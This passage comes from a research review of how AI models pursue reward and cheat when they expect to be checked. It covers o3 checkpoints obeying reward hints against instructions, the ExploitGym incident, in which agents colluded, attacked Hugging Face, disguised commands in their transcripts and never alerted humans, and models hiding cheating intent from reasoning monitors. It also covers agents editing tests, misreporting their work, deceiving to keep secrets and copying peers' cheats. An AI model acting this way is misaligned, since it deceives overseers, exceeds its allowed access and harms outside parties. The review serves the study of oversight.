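The late checkpoint followed the grader's preferences. A model whose goal was only to complete the task, or one with a fixed habit of breaking promises, would have broken the promise about equally often in both conditions. One whose goal was to please OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. Before the checkpoint had seen any of the invented documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the first condition, so it may already have assumed that graders care about finished work. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

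This is the best evidence so far that capability training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks its grader rewards, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, nearly always the ones about the grader. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither better memory nor longer reasoning adequately explained the growing gap.

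The result also depends on the method. When the researchers stated the preferences in the prompt instead, both the early and the late checkpoint favoured the grader, but the gap did not grow with training. They attribute this to the late checkpoint's habit of reasoning about what a test is for, and partly to its weaker response to instructions in general. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers also count the absence of the increase they expected as evidence against the prompt method. A separate method of changing beliefs would be a useful check.

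### A hint against an instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on checkpoints from the same line of models. The user tells the model whether to give an odd or an even number, and stray text in the prompt suggests that the opposite kind will earn reward. A model that follows the hint chooses an apparent reward over a direct instruction.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, and more often than the version of o3 that OpenAI released. It did so when the text labeled the number a "score" or "grade", but not when the label was "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying the text. It even decoded a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to, and warnings of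 an audit didn't stop it either.

The test doesn't rule out other motives. The hint is only text, and printing a particular number doesn't change any real reward. In many cases the model's reasoning went through several theories of what the testers wanted, and sometimes concluded that following the hint was the intended solution. A person taking a strange exam might do the same without caring about marks for their own sake.

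Evidence from inside models has a similar limitation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When researchers suppressed representations of a grader in Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward and its behaviour changed, mostly in style and presentation. A model can therefore adjust its work for a grader without having reward as its main goal.

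### Observations that would separate the motives

Pursuit of reward, approval and task completion lead to different choices once the three come apart.

| What the model pursues | It comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | It can raise its recorded score in a way the grader would condemn | Finishing the task would lower its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward itself | Changes its behaviour | Raises the score | Leaves the task unfinished |
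| The grader's approval | Changes its behaviour | Leaves the score alone | Leaves the task unfinished |
| Completion of the task | Carries on as before | Leaves the score alone | Finishes the task |

The experiment with invented documents makes the first comparison, and the late o3 checkpoint did not behave like a model that aims only to complete the task. The number test comes close to making the third comparison. Neither experiment distinguishes a model that pursues reward from one that pursues approval. An experiment that did so would have to make a model choose between a higher score and its grader's approval, in a setting the model finds believable. The 2024 experiment with the editable reward function came closest, but the function was so obviously broken that repairing it could look like helping.

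A model that pursues approval has as much reason to give its overseer a believable false report as a model that pursues reward does. But only a model that pursues reward itself has a direct reason to seize the machinery that records it. The evidence from o3 is therefore more relevant to lying to overseers than to the takeover that Cohen and colleagues describe.

A model might also pursue reward as a means to another goal, for instance because a high score keeps developers from retraining it. A reader of the number test argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious hack because the hack would expose it. The reply was that developers rarely respond to minor cheating with retraining that would remove a hidden goal, so even a model with such a goal might see little risk in taking the reward.

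Researchers could settle this by observing what the model does once it believes that its score can no longer affect what happens to it. It should keep pursuing reward if it values reward for its own sake, and stop if reward was only a means to something else. But the late o3 checkpoint responded to almost any question about reward by speculating at length about what the testers wanted to see, so it would be hard to convince such a model that its answers no longer had consequences.

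## What models do when they expect to be checked

An agent that expects a check can do the work honestly or try to get past the check, and in theory either can be the better strategy. Audits deter cheating if the evidence survives and the penalty is large enough, but penalties encourage concealment when the agent would lose less by hiding its cheating than by being penalised for it. The evidence on current models is also mixed. Much of the apparent conflict goes away once we separate the cases by what changed: the chance of detection, the payoffs, the agent's beliefs about them, or its instructions.

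### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. To pass, the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Some of the flaws may not allow this, and OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

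OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

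The unsolved tasks drove much of this behaviour. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had longer to work.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI checked only the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had already seen the answer called themselves "poisoned" because they expected its first appearance in the transcript to disqualify them. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

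So the agents tried to fool a check that did not exist. Some tried to make their records look legitimate, and others tried to learn how the scorer worked, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted information about the scorer. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, though the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

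### What the agents hid, and from whom

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents disguised commands so that the record showed something other than what had happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests of the method, and they saw no agent use it to pass a task. They also found no agent that had rewritten earlier parts of its transcript, although many wanted to.

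The 7% figure is probably too low. The search missed some disguised commands that the investigators later found by other means, and a more thorough disguise would have been harder to spot. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, even though some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors read records other than those transcripts, or OpenAI had not observed the same cases.

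The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. They did not seem interested in hiding their reasoning, and one wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" They often wrote about getting past automated security checks but seldom about evading people. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

Detection alone would not have been enough to stop the agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity during an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to the agents and decided the run could continue.

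### Why an imaginary audit led to concealment

These agents would have earned nothing by stopping when a task was impossible, and the only stated penalty for using another route was failing the task. They therefore didn't face the severe penalties that deterrence theory requires when audits are rare or unreliable.

Expecting an audit can affect whether an agent disguises a cheat. For example, suppose passing the audit is worth 1, and the agent expects the audit to catch an undisguised cheat 95% of the time and a disguised one 60% of the time. Disguising the cheat lowers the payoff by 0.05.

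| | No audit expected | Audit expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat openly | 1 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and disguise it | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Disguise is a waste of effort unless there is an audit, which makes it the best option. The scorer was never going to notice how an agent got the flag, so agents only had to believe that it might for concealment to seem worthwhile. This belief was hard to correct because submitting an answer usually ended an agent's run, so the agent could no longer tell the others what had happened.

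A real audit of the same kind might have had the same effect. It would have kept a copied flag from passing, but the agents would still have gained nothing by stopping unless they received credit for reporting that a task was impossible.

The calculation does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others, which makes little sense for an agent that cares only about its own score. Several of these volunteers believed they were already "poisoned" and so had little left to lose, but others still had large budgets. Many agents also wrote that they wanted to help their peers. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to the message board.

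The incident also does not show that training had selected for concealment, although OpenAI did find that training had rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program got access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure also became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. But an agent that earns reward by cheating has no need to hide it unless something penalises open cheating. To show selection for concealment, researchers would have to find that hidden cheating earned reward in training where open cheating did not, and that hidden cheating became more common as a result.

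A simpler explanation for the concealment is that the agents read about a check and planned around it. A model that had never been penalised for open cheating could do the same. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model, penalising only one for detected cheating, and then give both an impossible task and the same description of an audit. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

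### Penalising what the reasoning reveals

Baker and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that training can teach concealment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises their results. They found that a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's reasoning. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, so that visible reasoning about cheating lowered the reward. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed their intent.

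Here the rewards changed, and the agents did not need to believe anything about the monitor. Cheating still earned reward if the reasoning beside it looked innocent, so training could reinforce cheating and innocent-looking reasoning together. The overseer lost a source of evidence, and the cheating remained. Vaid also cites Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that concealment can arise when training penalises only a model's final actions, and that the concealed cheating carried over to new tasks.

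This may help explain why the agents in July were so candid. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning and suggest that the agents may have learned to ignore the possibility that scorers would read it. If so, the investigators could follow the agents' plans partly because no one had penalised the agents for writing them down.

### Announcing an auditor

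*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* more directly tested the effect of expecting a check, using its coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the contradictory one. In half the episodes, the prompt included a notice that a human auditor would review every file change.

| Model | Cheated, no auditor mentioned | Cheated, auditor mentioned |
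| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Two Claude models never cheated in either condition. The planned analysis covered those two and three of the models in the table, and the reduction in cheating it found was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Exploratory comparisons for individual models suggest that announcing an auditor reduces cheating a great deal in some models and not at all in others.

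The announcement gave the agents information only about detection. It did not say that the auditor would object to cheating or that an objection would have consequences, and the prompt still said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. So an agent could reasonably have expected credit even if the auditor saw it cheat.

Models that expected scrutiny did not always hide what they had done, either. Kimi's reasoning included whether someone would notice in 72% of its cheating episodes, yet its reports at least partly disclosed what it had done in all of them. Gemini recognised the conflict in its reasoning in every cheating episode, but in 82% of those episodes its report left the problem out or misrepresented the program. Across the five models, the reports clearly explained the conflict in 30% of the cheating episodes.

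### Making the honest option explicit

In the same study, the auditor reduced cheating much less than the sentence about priority mentioned earlier. In matching episodes with neither the sentence nor an auditor, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. With the sentence, no model cheated in 280 episodes.

The two Claude models account for 80 of those episodes and had not cheated before, so only the other 200 could show a reduction. If those 200 were independent and equally likely to involve cheating, finding none would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. Cheating fell far more than it did with the auditor, and this required no monitoring, fines or further training.

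The added text told the agent which instruction had priority and also said that leaving the test failing and reporting the conflict was "an acceptable outcome". This assurance resembles the credit for stopping that several theorists recommend, but it consisted only of words. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two messages. Researchers could do that by giving some agents only the priority rule and others only the assurance.

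It is less clear how much this would help with agents like those in July. Their instructions already specified the route they had to take, and the agents often recognised that they were going beyond those instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They would have learned little from a priority rule, but permission to report an impossible task might have helped. OpenAI later found that attacks on off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran its models with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. These results are preliminary and do not show how much of the reduction came from the instructions.

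Instructions can also make honesty harder. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company where AI agents assigned work on behalf of employees. Two employees had privately said they did not want to work with a particular colleague, but one of them had to. Their agents had to keep this private while other agents pressed them for their reasons. Among the agents based on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason, although nobody had told them to deceive.

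When Taraz and colleagues varied the strength of the confidentiality instruction, the share of agents that disclosed the private preference fell from 71% with no instruction to 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strong one. The agents followed instructions closely, but an agent could not be honest, keep the secret and get the assignment its employee wanted all at once. In the coding experiment, the added text worked, but there the agent could satisfy it by telling the truth.

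### When agents see what happened to others

Audits are usually meant to deter the agent whose work they examine, but other agents may also see the result. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents in a team could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. The record normally marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and as rejected if it didn't.

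Among agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated with an empty record. For many agents, being told how code was accepted apparently outweighed the rule against cheating.

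When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat made agents less likely to copy it but did not stop them all. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record that was nearly always labeled as rejected.

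The reviewer made detection almost certain, so an agent that cared about acceptance had almost nothing to gain by copying the cheat. But it may not have had much to lose either, because correct code failed the faulty test and would also have counted as rejected under the ordinary rules of the record. The experiment therefore shows that rejection does little to deter cheating when it carries no further penalty and honest work may be rejected too. It is weaker evidence about audits that let honest work pass.

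Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission for other agents, and that any visible cheat, even a rejected one, shows them how to cheat. The results fit both explanations. If the second is right, an overseer should remove rejected code from the shared record as well as label it. In the experiments, warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more than rejection did. After one teammate had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and 2 did after two warnings. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, however, 82% still cheated after a warning.

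Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. Three rounds after a planted agent's first cheat began to spread, 30% of agents cheated if the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. The effect of seeing a cheat can therefore carry over to new problems, but does not always.

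None of these experiments changed the models' weights, so an agent's expectations about approval can change its behaviour within a single task, without any selection for concealment. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Reading a low cheating rate

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a file another team was using and finished without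 reporting it.

The table combines rates from the tracker with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
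| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures show that current methods don't always lead to frequent cheating, unless the models with low rates are hiding most of their cheating. But the figures only compare models on the same tasks, so they don't show whether a model cheats less because of its training, its beliefs about detection or how it interprets instructions.

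If the test catches a share s of a model's cheating and raises no false alarms, the true rate is the measured rate divided by s. For GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat as often as Claude Fable 5.2, the test would have to miss about 80% of Astra's cheating and none of Fable's. For Astra to match Gemini 3.8 Flash, the test would have to miss almost 99% of Astra's cheating and none of Gemini's. Concealment could plausibly change the order near the top of the table, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

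An average can also hide a problem in one kind of task. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8%. Results from one kind of test may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments with contradictory or faulty tests, but it did in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200 written dilemmas in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, but cheated in 86% of the coding episodes.

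A low rate of cheating is more informative when cheating leaves a trace that the agent can't explain away. In the coding experiments, a program either passed the contradictory test or failed it, so cheating was counted whatever the agent wrote in its report. The result of zero in 280 episodes is therefore hard to attribute to better concealment. When the rate depends on a judge's reading of the agent's reasoning or report, a low rate could reflect better concealment, especially if training has penalised what such judges notice.

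Few real tasks have such a convenient test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model which exploits a task can appear to have an ability it lacks. Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting such exploits. His solution is to plant known loopholes in realistic tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes but may miss other ways of cheating.
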